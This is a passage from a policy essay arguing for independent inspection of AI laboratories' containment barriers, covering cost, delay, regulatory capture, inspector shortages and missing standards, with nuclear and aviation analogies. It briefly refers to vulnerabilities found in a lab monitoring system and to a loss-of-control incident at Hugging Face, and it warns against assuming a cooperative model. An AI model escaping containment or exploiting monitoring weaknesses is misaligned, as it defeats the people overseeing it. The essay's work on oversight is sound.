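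Containment can be inspected with less risk to trade secrets than most subjects, because inspectors need to see cables, settings and service accounts, but not the training methods that a rival would most like to copy. They should examine the settings on site and take no copies away. The published result can be short, such as which criteria the laboratory met and when. Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a written finding that a barrier failed could be used in court. Companies in other dangerous industries face the same risk, and it is a poor reason for a laboratory to avoid finding out whether its barriers work.

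In the March pilot, one person working for three weeks found several vulnerabilities in a monitoring system. OpenAI's halt after its September incident lasted 11 days. A full inspection would need a bigger team, and staff would have to spend time helping, but it would have to prevent only a few such halts to cover its cost.

A two-week inspection would take up about an eighth of the time in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles, so delay is a fair concern. Vogtle's ten years are a poor guide to how long inspection takes, because most of that time went to building the plant. NRC staff reviewed items as the company finished them, rather than reading all 398 notices at the end. AI inspectors could do the same while a laboratory builds its evaluation network. Only the witnessed tests and a final check of the settings would then remain before the run.

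Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects more broadly in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that no single licensing body could cover the full range of AI's risks, and that such a body would hold too much power over a technology with so many uses. He would have private firms do much of the work of verifying safety claims. His objection is a strong argument against asking one agency to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against inspecting a boundary, where the inspector checks whether traffic leaves a building. Private firms could do that inspection too, as they do under the Common Criteria, as long as someone other than the customer checks their work.

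### Capture

An inspector who depends on the inspected company may come to share its point of view. The Nimrod's independent adviser supported the sign-off without reading the manufacturer's reports. US aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, before two crashes killed 346 people. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology points to the limits of third-party assessment in finance and aviation, and warns that evaluations can turn into a "checkbox exercise" unless there are measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

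The company can pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a reactor owner can't switch to a more lenient regulator. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund that assigns inspectors and rotates them every year or two. Inspectors could still hope for a job at the laboratory they inspect, so their contracts should also make them wait before taking one.

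Capture can also happen when companies write the standard. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Three leading developers could set requirements that suit their own equipment and ruin a smaller rival. A requirement stated as a measured result, such as a limit of 10 MB a day, is less open to this than one that prescribes a product, because a small laboratory can meet it by unplugging a cable.

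### Too few inspectors and no agreed standard

Industry insiders doubt that the US government's centre for AI standards has the expertise or money to examine frontier systems properly, according to ETV Bharat. Some of them presumably work for companies that would prefer a body of their own, but METR and Redwood's reliance on unreliable agents suggests that the shortage is real.

Qualified inspectors are probably easier to find for containment than for alignment. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, but banks, hospitals and armies all employ people who can check a firewall against its specification. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, competent security engineers could have checked whether those methods were in place. The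 essay also cautions that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will get harder as they improve, so an inspection team would also need people who understand what the newest models can do.

The lack of an agreed standard is the most serious objection. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes best practice as something developers and others still have to establish, which could later inform formal standards. AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, but it expects to publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In the United States, a June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of certain models before release, but the criteria for choosing those models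 are classified, so developers can't design to them.

Inspection can begin before a universal standard exists. The criteria at Vogtle were part of that plant's licence, and each Common Criteria evaluation uses the security target for one product. A laboratory could likewise propose a requirement, a test and an acceptance criterion for its next dangerous evaluation, and inspectors could start from those.

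Under this approach, a developer that writes its own target can choose an easy one, as Windows 2000 illustrates. At Vogtle, the NRC had to approve the list before construction and could refuse. Someone with the same authority would have to review an AI laboratory's proposal and reject it if it assumed a cooperative model or a harmless package store. A body that three developers create, fund and can leave would find that difficult.
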